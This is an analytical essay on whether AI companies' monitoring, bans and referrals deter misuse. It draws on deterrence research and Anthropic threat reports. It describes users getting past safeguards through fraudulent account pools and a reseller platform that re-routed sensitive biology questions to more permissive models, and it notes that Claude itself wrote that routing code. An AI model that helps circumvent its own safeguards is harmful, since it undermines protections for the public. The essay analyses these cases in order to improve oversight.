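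The next risk report, in August, does not seem to have formally withdrawn the February judgement. thezvi found that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. The blog rud.is (2026) drew attention to the 30-day rule, which the report explained as a way to detect misuse spread across several requests. Anthropic has since listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's layers of protection. So offline monitoring appears to have returned in practice, now to find patterns of misuse as well as jailbreaks.

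Customers then objected, because banks, law firms and hospitals often can't let an outside company keep their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it. In the replacement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems still search a rolling window of conversations for signs of serious misuse. But the customer can store the data, and the customer's own staff receive the alerts, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have their data deleted immediately, although Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to them.

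This arrangement may frighten a bank employee more than the old one, because the person reading the alert works for their employer, who knows their name and can dismiss them. But if the organisation is running the harmful project, the alert goes to the people responsible for it. According to CX Today, OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with a system that monitors its most advanced models without retaining prompts or answers. If nobody keeps the conversation, a human reviewer will presumably have little to read afterwards.

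In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic said that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention and checks on who the user is. Its evidence included a reseller that had hidden virologists' requests behind a service that stores nothing. This seems at odds with what the company wrote in February, but both statements can be true, because searching old conversations for jailbreaks is a different task from using them to trace a suspect. The statements also show that the chance of review depends on staff time, privacy rules and what large customers will accept, as well as on how good the classifiers are. Someone planning misuse has no reliable way to know which rules are in force, and may not try to find out.

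More automation could raise that chance. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, beginning with cyberattacks on some of its products. If such a system raised the chance of review from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of a ban in the illustrative chain would rise from 36 to 65 percent, and the chance of legal action would rise to only about 1.2 percent.

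### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Reviewers who can't read everything have to decide which accounts look most dangerous. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) suggests this is getting harder. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared each user's actions with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

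About two thirds of the users had sought help preparing an attack, such as writing malicious software. Only 6.5 percent had used the model to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference given that security teams often judge attackers by how many techniques they know. One state-sponsored spying operation used 30, no more than many medium-risk users, although its agent ran mostly on its own and the company gave it the maximum risk score of 100. The most dangerous users stood out because they had built software around the model that let it carry out a series of steps with hardly any human direction.

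Among the 832 banned accounts Anthropic studied, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The company considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but it could also mean that the company got better at catching dangerous people. The sample includes only banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail to study, so a change in what they chose to record could also shift the figures.

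For the same reason, the study can't show how certain a ban is. Calculating that would require knowing how many people used the model for cyberattacks and kept their accounts. The company caught four out of five offenders if 200 people did so, but fewer than one in ten if 8,000 did.

### From an account to a person

A company can close an account without knowing whose it is. In one case from September, Anthropic banned a user in China who had been drafting plans for a weapon that intercepts torpedoes, and said it could not attribute the work to any specific person or organisation. When Anthropic says it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, who may all still be working.

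The account holder may not be the person typing. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic's rules and warnings couldn't deter them because they didn't know the rules applied to them, and closing the accounts punished Moonshot instead.

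Identification doesn't guarantee a referral either. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the attacker's first account but did not refer it to the police.

Referral is more certain when the misuse involves child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases (Anthropic, 2026). US law has long required online providers to report this material when they find it, but has only permitted them to disclose a threat to someone's life. The evidence is also clearer. About 84 percent of the reports came from matching a file against a database of known illegal images, which requires little judgment. A question about a pathogen is harder to assess because either a student or a murderer could ask it, and there is no similar database for checking a user's intentions.

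Anthropic does not publish a count of the people it has reported for seeking weapons. Even if it did, it would still be unclear how many of them were punished, because police may investigate for months without telling the company, and a person who has only asked questions may not have committed a crime.

### What a ban costs the person who receives it

A ban is barely a penalty for many users, though this report has counted it as one so far. Someone using a false name loses roughly the money and effort it takes to open another account. The following figures are again invented and rest on the assumption that each user is risk neutral.

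| User | Loss from a ban | Expected loss at a 36% chance | Expected loss at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a throwaway account | $30 | $11 | $30 |
| A freelance programmer who works through the account | $2,000 | $720 | $1,980 |
| A biologist with a verified identity whose employer hears of the ban | $50,000 | $18,000 | $49,500 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a ban has an expected cost of $50 for the biologist, which makes it a bigger threat than a nearly certain ban is for the first user. The criminologists' advice to favour certainty over severity assumes that people mind the sanction. In the New Jersey trial of unpaid court debts, the threat that worked was jail. Banning throwaway accounts more reliably adds little deterrence, because their users lose almost nothing when they are banned.

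Serious operators treat bans as a running cost. Anthropic reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic closed the first. The reseller that served virologists was back within days. If an account costs $30 and lasts a week, a project that needs help for 20 weeks spends $600 on accounts, less than most people would spend on laboratory equipment. The interruptions may be a bigger nuisance than the expense, since each new account starts without the earlier conversations.

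People with something to lose, by contrast, have reason to be careful even if detection is unlikely. A ban could harm the career of a scientist whose institution arranged access, and a small software company may have built its whole product on its account. Tying accounts to real identities would give more users a reason to be careful, as long as the identities are genuine and somebody who matters to the user learns of the ban.

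But these same people are also harmed by mistaken bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000, about one in ten. That isn't the error rate for all bans, because an innocent biologist has much more reason to appeal than someone with a throwaway account. If a company makes bans more painful by telling employers or other AI companies about them, each mistaken ban also does more harm.

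The small chance of prosecution could still matter more than the ban. Suppose the user with the throwaway account would pay a million dollars to stay out of prison, and that legal action always leads to prison. A 0.65 percent chance of prison then has an expected cost of about $6,500, some 600 times that of the likely ban. On Becker's model, nearly all the deterrence would come from the last and least likely step. The interviews with young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix are a reason to doubt this, because a higher perceived risk made no visible difference to those who put it below 30 percent. A user who has never heard of anyone being prosecuted over a chatbot conversation may treat a 0.65 percent chance as zero. Publicity about real cases might therefore deter more misuse than improving the classifiers further, at least among people who are afraid of prison.

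### Why counting bans doesn't measure deterrence

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) had reported for the previous six months. This increase does not necessarily mean that enforcement is working or that misuse is out of control.

The number of bans supports neither conclusion. It equals the number of people who misuse the model, times the accounts each opens, times the chance that the company closes an account, plus the bans made in error. Any of these could have risen. Suppose 1,000 people attempt misuse with one account each and the company bans 36 percent of them, for 360 bans. If the threat of a ban then deters half of them while the detection rate doubles to 72 percent, there are still 360 bans, even though misuse has halved. If instead nobody is deterred, but each of the 360 banned users opens four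 more accounts and loses those too, the count rises to 1,800.

The total also mixes very different offenders, including people who broke the terms of service, people who connected from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and resellers who create fake accounts by the thousand. It doesn't show how many of the 11.4 million had asked about a weapon, but the number is probably tiny.

Above all, the count, like arrest figures, leaves out everyone who considered an offence and decided against it. To measure how many people a warning or ban policy deters, a company would have to compare similar users who did and didn't encounter it, as the researchers who ran the decoy websites did.

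The earlier steps are easier to measure. A company could have testers open accounts, pursue a harmful project in disguise, and record how many accounts are flagged, how many reach a reviewer and how long the ban takes. Staff could also read a random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged, though with misuse as rare as one conversation in 100,000, they would need to read a huge number to find any. The company could also publish how many banned users it later recognises under another name, which would give a lower limit on how often people return.

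## Ideologically motivated attackers who accept punishment

An ideologically motivated attacker might not pay anything to stay out of prison, whereas the user with the throwaway account would have paid a million dollars. If so, making the penalty harsher or more certain doesn't change the attacker's decision in Becker's model. But such a person usually still wants the attack to work, so the authorities can threaten its success as well as his freedom.

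### Fear of failure

Suppose an attacker values a successful mass-casualty attack at V = 1,000, in whatever units he likes, and thinks an attempt would succeed with probability q = 0.1. If he doesn't care what happens to him afterwards, the attempt is worth

q × V = 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

The attacker could carry out a conventional attack instead, which would be more likely to succeed but would kill far fewer people. That attack is worth only 30 to him, so he chooses the larger one. Doubling the penalty would not change the value of either attack to him. Even if he minded prison a little, he would face the same sentence for both, so lengthening it would give him no reason to prefer one over the other.

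Now suppose the police stop the larger plot before the attack with probability d. The attempt is then worth

q × V × (1 − d) = 100 × (1 − d)

At d = 0.5, the AI-assisted attack is worth 50 to him, so he continues. Once d passes 0.7, it is worth less than the 30 he expects from the conventional attack, so he switches. The 30 already accounts for the chance that police stop the conventional attack, which is smaller because that attack takes less preparation. Certainty therefore still affects his choice, because he fears failure.

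Anything that lowers q has the same effect. If losing an AI model's help cut his chance of success from 10 to 5 percent, the attempt would be worth 50 × (1 − d), and he would switch once d passed 0.4. Blocking help and catching plotters therefore reinforce each other, and neither needs to be close to perfect.

The d in this calculation is the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the police will stop him. If he guesses 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, he goes ahead, and the police stop him nine times out of ten. Deterrence has failed, but his actual chance of success has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent.

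In the model, deterrence can also be only a limited success, because an attacker who gives up on a pathogen may use a gun instead. Some people want only the catastrophe. If a conventional attack is worth nothing to such a person, he keeps trying at any d below 1 unless the effort of preparing deters him. If he counts that effort as a loss of 10, for example, he stops once d passes 0.9.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

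Some hijackers wanted money or a flight to Cuba, and others had a political cause. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) compared how the two groups responded to new security measures. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. They expected terrorists to respond less, because people who plan patiently for a cause may still care little about what happens to them.

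They collected 1,101 hijacking attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 from 1947 to 1985, for which they had the most detail. For each measure, they estimated the change in the hazard of a new attempt, which is roughly how quickly one attempt followed another. The table gives their estimates converted to percentages.

| Measure | Change in non-terrorist hijackings (700 cases) | Change in terrorist hijackings (123 cases) |
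|---|---|---|
| Cuba makes hijacking a crime, October 1970 | 13% lower | 119% higher |
| Tighter screening in the US, January 1972 | 2% lower | 64% lower |
| Metal detectors and police at US checkpoints, and a US–Cuba agreement to return or try hijackers, early 1973 | 63% lower | 47% lower |

Only the 63 percent fall was statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings and had no impact on terrorist ones.

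That conclusion is stronger than the figures allow. A 47 percent fall is large, and it only just missed the study's threshold for significance. With so few terrorist cases, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of about a sixth. Dugan and colleagues also tested the difference between the two groups directly and called the support for their hypothesis weak. The study shows that ordinary hijackers responded to the detectors, but leaves it uncertain whether terrorists did.

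Differences in exposure to the detectors may explain some of the gap. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where detectors were first installed, and the study had no data on when airports in other countries adopted them. The count of attempts is also incomplete, because the American aviation agency's records left out anyone caught before passing the security gate. A detector that caught an armed man would therefore lower the count without deterring anyone. The fall in hijackings by ordinary hijackers thus combines the effect of deterrence with that of stopping people at the gate.

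Cuba's law had a clearer effect on the people it targeted. After it took effect, the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. Dugan and colleagues classify the law as an increase in severity, but for a hijacker whose whole purpose was to live freely in Havana, being jailed in Cuba also defeated that purpose. A penalty that prevents people from achieving their goal may deter them even when an equally unpleasant penalty without that effect would not.

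Metal detectors also seem to have pushed some attackers into other crimes. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth 2012) cites a study by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that hijackings fell and other hostage-taking rose after the detectors were introduced. The model predicts this shift when d rises for one kind of attack and the attacker has another available.

### When crackdowns bring more attacks

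In these examples, the attacker's V and the number of people who share it have stayed fixed. A crackdown can raise both. Researchers call it backlash when a punishment leads to more of the violence it was supposed to prevent.

LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, looked for it in six British interventions against republican violence between 1969 and 1992. The risk of new attacks rose after three of the six and fell after one. A summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance says the other two seemed to have no effect, and names the three that apparently backfired:

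- internment, in which Britain detained nearly 2,000 suspects
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as criminals rather than political prisoners, and of making the local police responsible for security
- the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar

The exception was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops. Soldiers on the street make an attack harder to carry out, much as visible police make a robbery harder, whereas internment and shootings mostly affect people the state already suspects. This one success is limited evidence that denial worked and punishment didn't, because governments tend to send troops when violence is at its worst, and it might have fallen anyway. Timing also makes the failures hard to interpret, since Britain may have cracked down because it expected more violence.

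*Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, a related University of Maryland thesis, covered 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups over the same years. In five of six cases, at least one group became more active after the government intervened.

Backlash against a crackdown can outweigh the gain in certainty of punishment. Suppose 20 people are each planning an attack that has a 10 percent chance of success if police don't stop it, and police stop one plot in five. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 1.6. A harsh crackdown raises the share of plots stopped to one in two, but angers so many people that the number of plotters doubles. Although each plotter is now much more likely to be caught, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 40 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.

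Dugan and Chenoweth studied Israel's actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Software extracted the actions from about 243,000 Reuters articles, and research assistants checked the results by hand and corrected about 30 percent of them. Repressive actions ranged from threats and curfews to air strikes, and conciliatory actions ranged from words of praise to withdrawing from a town. Dugan and Chenoweth compared the number of repressive and conciliatory actions each month with the number of Palestinian attacks on Israelis the following month. The data included 1,208 attacks.

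More repression was not followed by fewer attacks in any of the three periods studied. In the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000 and became known for suicide bombings, each additional repressive action was associated with about 2 percent more attacks the following month, and each additional conciliatory action with about 5 percent fewer.

The evidence that conciliation reduced attacks is weaker in the earlier years. Over the whole period, attacks rose slightly as conciliatory actions increased to about eight a month, then began to fall. But on the fitted curve, attacks don't drop below the level for a month with no conciliation until there are about 16 actions, roughly twice the monthly average. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that making only a few gestures led Palestinians to doubt Israel's sincerity.

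Repression might also precede attacks without causing them. If Israeli intelligence expected a wave of bombings and the army acted on the warning, repression would come before the bombings in the data. The analysis controls for the number of attacks in the previous four months but can't control for what the intelligence services knew. Every month also included some repression, so the study has no evidence of what would happen without it, and Dugan and Chenoweth don't advise governments to stop punishing people who break the law. Backlash is common but doesn't always follow repression. They cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall in which indiscriminate state violence was followed by about 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks over three months.

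Dugan and Chenoweth's main theoretical point is that governments can also make the alternatives to violence more attractive. The attacker in the model would need an alternative worth more than 100, which no government is likely to offer him. A sympathiser who sends the group money and values the attack at 5 might need very little. Dugan and Chenoweth accordingly found more promise in gestures toward the Palestinian population, which the groups relied on for recruits and support, than in concessions to the militants.

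An AI company has little to offer either of them, but it is unlikely to provoke much backlash. No one is known to have taken up arms because a company closed their account. The nearest equivalent to internment would be banning users because of their nationality or religion, which would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong and would give recruiters a grievance to exploit.

### Aum Shinrikyo

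The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is best known for releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, but it had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed these efforts through interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, in a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

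The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. A state can hardly deter such a man by threatening his future. His inner circle moved toward mass murder in steps. In 1988 they secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident. The next year they killed the follower's friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek writes that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. Each crime also made it harder for members to leave, since they were now criminals.

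The police missed later chances too. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it hoped was a toxin around several sites, including the imperial palace. It harmed no one, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a strange substance coming from one of the cult's buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Yet the cult did fear discovery. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material because investigators might have traced an order back to it, and this may have contributed to the programme's failure. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the biological programme or the chemical weapons plant the cult was building on the land, but the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological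 facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992, so the arrests had apparently delayed it by more than a year.

In 1995 the prospect of a police raid provoked Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway instead of deterring it. Police had already traced chemical purchases to one of the cult's front companies after an earlier gas attack in the city of Matsumoto, according to an account from FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. On 1 January the newspaper Yomiuri reported sarin residue near one of the cult's buildings. As such reports multiplied, the cult's leader, Asahara, and others began to fear a raid, and he ordered the subway attack to prevent it, as Japan's Ministry of Justice explains in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

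A likely reason for the difference is that by 1995 the cult had a weapon that worked. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe he wants if he attacks today, and a 10 percent chance if he keeps working on the weapon. If attacking today is worth 50 to him, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − d), where d is now the chance of a raid before he finishes. He waits while he thinks d is below 0.5. Above that he attacks at once, so he never reaches 0.7, where he would have settled for a conventional attack. If he has no usable weapon, attacking today is worth nothing, and the fear of a raid can only make him hide or destroy what he has.

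The effect of a visible warning therefore depends on when it comes. Early in a project, it may scare the plotter off or at least slow him down, but later it may lead him to attack sooner, unless the police arrive before he can act. A company that closes an account gives such a warning, usually without knowing how far along the user is.

Aum is a single, very odd case, and much of the story comes from what members recalled many years later. Bleek attributes the failure of its biological weapons as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might have succeeded while the samples sat untested.

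### Can terrorists be deterred?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials and scholars thought terrorists could not be deterred. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who saw limited value in deterrence against modern terrorism, and President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy, which said that "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." The reasoning was that Cold War deterrence threatened a government that had cities to lose, while a hijacker who intends to die has already given up his life, the most valuable thing anyone could take from him.

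Trager also quotes a RAND study by Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins that calls the concept of deterrence too limiting and too naïve for the war on terrorism. Davis and Jenkins wanted a broader strategy of influence aimed at the whole system around the attacker, including financiers and supporters who have property and families they don't want to lose. They didn't mean that threats are useless.

Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argue that states can threaten a group's political goals even when its members are ready to die for them. For example, a movement that wants self-rule for one region may refuse to help global jihadists if helping them would end its chances of a settlement. Alex Wilner, another defender of deterrence, adds that states can weaken the religious or moral justification for an attack. In the model, this lowers V. If the attacker starts to suspect that his God condemns the act,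 and V falls from 1,000 to 250, the attempt is worth only 25 and he no longer wants to make it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "deterrence" means. The sceptics are mostly right if it means only threatening the bomber with prison, but mostly wrong if it also includes making the bomber's supplier nervous. NSI's (2024) review of this research urges anyone applying deterrence to terrorism to define the level of analysis and match the means of influence to the intended outcome. For mass-casualty plots, four roles seem worth separating.

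| Who | What the person could lose | What might change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A suicidal attacker | The success of the attack | Expecting to fail |
| A lone attacker who hopes to survive or become famous | The attack, recognition, perhaps freedom | Expecting an arrest before the attack |
| The leaders of a group | Members, money, public support, political goals | Expecting the attack to hurt the cause |
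| A supplier or helper | Income, career, freedom | A real chance of punishment |

The supplier behaves like the thieves in the criminologists' studies. Suppose he makes 10 on a sale and would lose 500 by going to prison. At a 1 percent chance of prison his expected loss is 5, and he sells. At 5 percent it is 25, and he refuses. If losing the supplier cuts the attacker's chance of success from 10 percent to 2, the expected value of the attempt falls from 100 to 20, and the attacker turns to something else. A higher chance of punishment for the supplier can therefore stop an attacker who does not fear punishment himself. Resellers of AI accounts might be deterred in the same way, because most of them are presumably motivated by money.

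A lone attacker has no accomplice who might inform on him and, if he can do everything himself, no supplier to deter. He also has no cause that a government could negotiate over, or at least nobody authorised to negotiate for it. This makes him hard to influence, but working alone also limits what he can do. AI could weaken that limit by giving one person some of the expertise that a group would otherwise have to recruit.

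Even a suicidal attacker may care about the people he leaves behind. Dugan and Chenoweth cite research by Efraim Benmelech and colleagues, who found that when Israel demolished the homes of Palestinian suicide attackers' families, later suicide attacks fell, while preventive demolitions led to a sharp increase. The first result suggests that the state can deter someone who doesn't mind dying, but only by punishing relatives who may have had no part in the attack. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* calls it reductionist to claim that terrorists can't be deterred, but argues that the threats needed would conflict with American beliefs about justice and human rights.

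That objection doesn't apply to denial, which needs no threat against anyone's family. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, Kirchofer draws on Israel's long experience to look for ways to persuade armed groups that attacking is impossible, too risky or too costly. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, is much more pessimistic about the same experience, counting failures to deter Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021 as well as on October 7. Lieberman argues that combining repeated limited blows with strong defences can trap a state in a war of attrition, which the weaker side can see as a way to win.

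Strong defences may not be enough if even a foiled attack brings the cause attention. Suppose the model values that attention at 40. The attempt is then worth at least 40, however good the police are, so the attacker never switches to the conventional attack worth 30. Dugan and colleagues raise a similar possibility about hijackings, where drawing attention to a cause may count as success even if the hijackers die. For this kind of attacker, the police do better to stop plots quietly. But other plotters don't learn from quiet arrests that d is high, so a government has to guess which kind of attacker it is dealing with. A plot that ends while the plotter is still asking a chatbot questions probably gives the cause little to celebrate either way.

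### Extremists who use AI

Most of this evidence comes from attacks involving guns, bombs and aeroplanes, and the research on extremists' use of AI is much newer. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, compare jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic extremists, who are drawn to violence without a conventional political programme. They find that each group uses the same AI capabilities differently and poses different risks with them. Safeguards based on a generic idea of extremist content miss these differences, and users can often bypass them.

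Nihilists are the most troubling case for deterrence theory. A nihilist may value the destruction itself, or the notoriety. He then has no political goal to threaten and doesn't need a population's support, so much of the reply to the sceptics doesn't apply to him. But he can still fear failure. He also has to carry out the attack to gain notoriety, since being arrested over a few suspicious conversations is unlikely to make him famous.

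Czerwinsky and Macdonald note that much AI-generated extremist material falls below the thresholds that trigger moderation, because many of these cover only obvious slogans or a narrow set of harms such as weapons and attack planning. This makes it harder to notice a dangerous person early, but matters less for detecting a weapons project, which will eventually involve the weapons content that moderation covers. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want AI laboratories and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely. One company may see a user's questions about biology as innocent and another may see his posts about mass death as bravado, but anyone who saw both would worry. However, niche sites are unlikely to join formal sharing schemes, and false alarms would be common because far more people post hateful material than plan to kill.

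In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain why. This one examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. These mistakes would raise q or lower d, the parts of the calculation that other people can change without the attacker's cooperation. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen. There is no such attack to study yet, but later events could prove the predictions wrong.

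## State-backed users who are protected from punishment

A scientist who asks an AI model for help with a dangerous virus may be doing the job his government pays him to do. He might fear prison as much as anyone, but his country's police are unlikely to arrest him for work the government ordered.

A ban also hardly hurts a state-backed user, because accounts are cheap and his employer pays for the next one. If his superiors have told him to use the model, he could be worse off if he stops than if he continues.

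An effective penalty therefore has to fall on the state, for example through sanctions, or on a named person whom another country can punish. Both require attributing the misuse to that state or person, which is harder than spotting a suspicious conversation.

### Five biology cases from 2026

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The researchers had got around the controls that block access from countries where the company doesn't offer its models.

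| Case | Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Blocked the requests that started the investigation |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the user to weak models |
| 3 | How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Let Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | An atlas of animal venoms, with software for designing new molecules | Mostly did not intervene |
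| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not intervene |

The first case began with a grant application that described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. In May the company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models instead of Claude. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

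The safeguards changed the operator's behaviour, since the platform stopped sending Claude the questions it would refuse, but this fell far short of deterring the research.

In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the messages went to two weak ones. The company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. This is the clearest success of the five, and it didn't depend on fear. That judgment relies on Anthropic's own estimate, though, and someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful.

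The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to keep novices from learning to make known weapons, while these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for connecting from unsupported regions. A user banned for that reason learns that the company noticed his location, but little about whether it objects to his research.

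Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some, though the company doesn't say how many, could have had dangerous uses. A search of the company's own records also can't show how many efforts it missed.

### What the company doesn't know

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and says it does not assert that they intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely evade its controls, not of an imminent biological threat. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company doesn't know whether the virus research in the first case was meant for a weapon.

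Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the threat report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That may be true, but it is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes, and the published evidence doesn't establish it.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents, so outsiders have little to check. In an article for The National, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims can't be verified and that the media repeat them uncritically. Anthropic says that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a good reason to withhold the names, but withholding them makes the complaint hard to answer.

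Anthropic also has interests of its own. The broadcaster WDBO noted that it published the report while planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection of essays on dissuading states from developing these weapons, the philosopher Alex John London had warned of a similar conflict of interest when companies that profit from an AI system also produce the research on what it can do. But some of the report's details are embarrassing for Anthropic. Claude wrote much of the code that the first operator used to steer questions away from it, which a company inventing stories to impress investors would probably have left out. Selection is a greater worry, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

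### What certainty means against a state

The certainty of punishment depends first on the chance of getting caught, and a state is harder to catch and punish than a thief. Someone has to notice the work, trace it to an institution, show that the government directs it, establish that its purpose is a weapon, and persuade other governments to impose a penalty. In the first of Anthropic's cases, the company traced the work to an institution but did not learn its purpose.

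The Soviet Union hid the purpose of its biological weapons programme even from most of the people working on it. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, it expanded a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. According to Anthropic's report, Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle. The others could honestly have told an investigator that their project was harmless.

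Soviet leaders had little reason to expect a penalty. The political scientist Joseph Nye writes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that verification under the convention is weak and amounts to reporting to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Americans also could not tell how far the programme had got. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programmes fail, writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that US intelligence alternately underestimated and overestimated it.

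Governments also suspect innocent countries. The collection's introduction cites Seth Carus's study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. He concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18, about two in five, probably never had one.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce what a government gains by obeying the rules. Suppose sanctions would cost a government 100, and it has a 60 percent chance of facing them if it starts a weapons programme. If the chance of being falsely accused and sanctioned without a programme is 10 percent, starting one adds 50 to the government's expected cost. If that chance is 40 percent, starting one adds only 20.

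Much greater certainty of punishment can be effective against a state, as Iraq's case shows. Iraq had worked on biological weapons since 1974, with plenty of money and foreign technology but poor results. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to accept the supervised destruction of its weapons of mass destruction. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, little remained of its biological weapons infrastructure by 1996.

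She argues that even imperfect inspections disrupt such programmes. A government that expects inspectors may stop the work, move it or destroy material. Living agents often don't survive a move, and a team that breaks up may lose skills that took years to acquire. Aum Shinrikyo likewise dismantled its laboratories for fear of a raid. An inspection can therefore set a programme back even if the threat of punishment doesn't persuade the government to give it up.

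But Iraq accepted inspectors only after a military defeat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Iraq also shows how badly attribution can go wrong. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion largely with the claims of an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist. A government that watched Iraq lose its weapons programme and then get invaded over one it no longer had might reasonably doubt that disarming would keep it safe.

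### Attribution as a deterrent

A biological attack can look like a natural outbreak, which may appeal to a government that wants to hurt an enemy without being blamed. In another Nuclear Threat Initiative essay, biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues that good attribution would remove much of that appeal. He estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity by 10 to 25 percent. The upper figure comes from his guesses that the prospect of a covert attack accounts for about half the motive for seeking biological weapons, and that attribution could eliminate at most half of that. Nobody has data that could test these figures, but they show how large an effect a supporter of attribution expects.

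Attribution is unlikely to deter a government that wants the world to know it has biological weapons. Some states may see these weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", which can only frighten enemies who know about it. A dictator may also misjudge the risk, or a faction may run the programme for its own reasons. Lewis thinks the governments most likely to want biological weapons may also be among those least likely to weigh the consequences sensibly.

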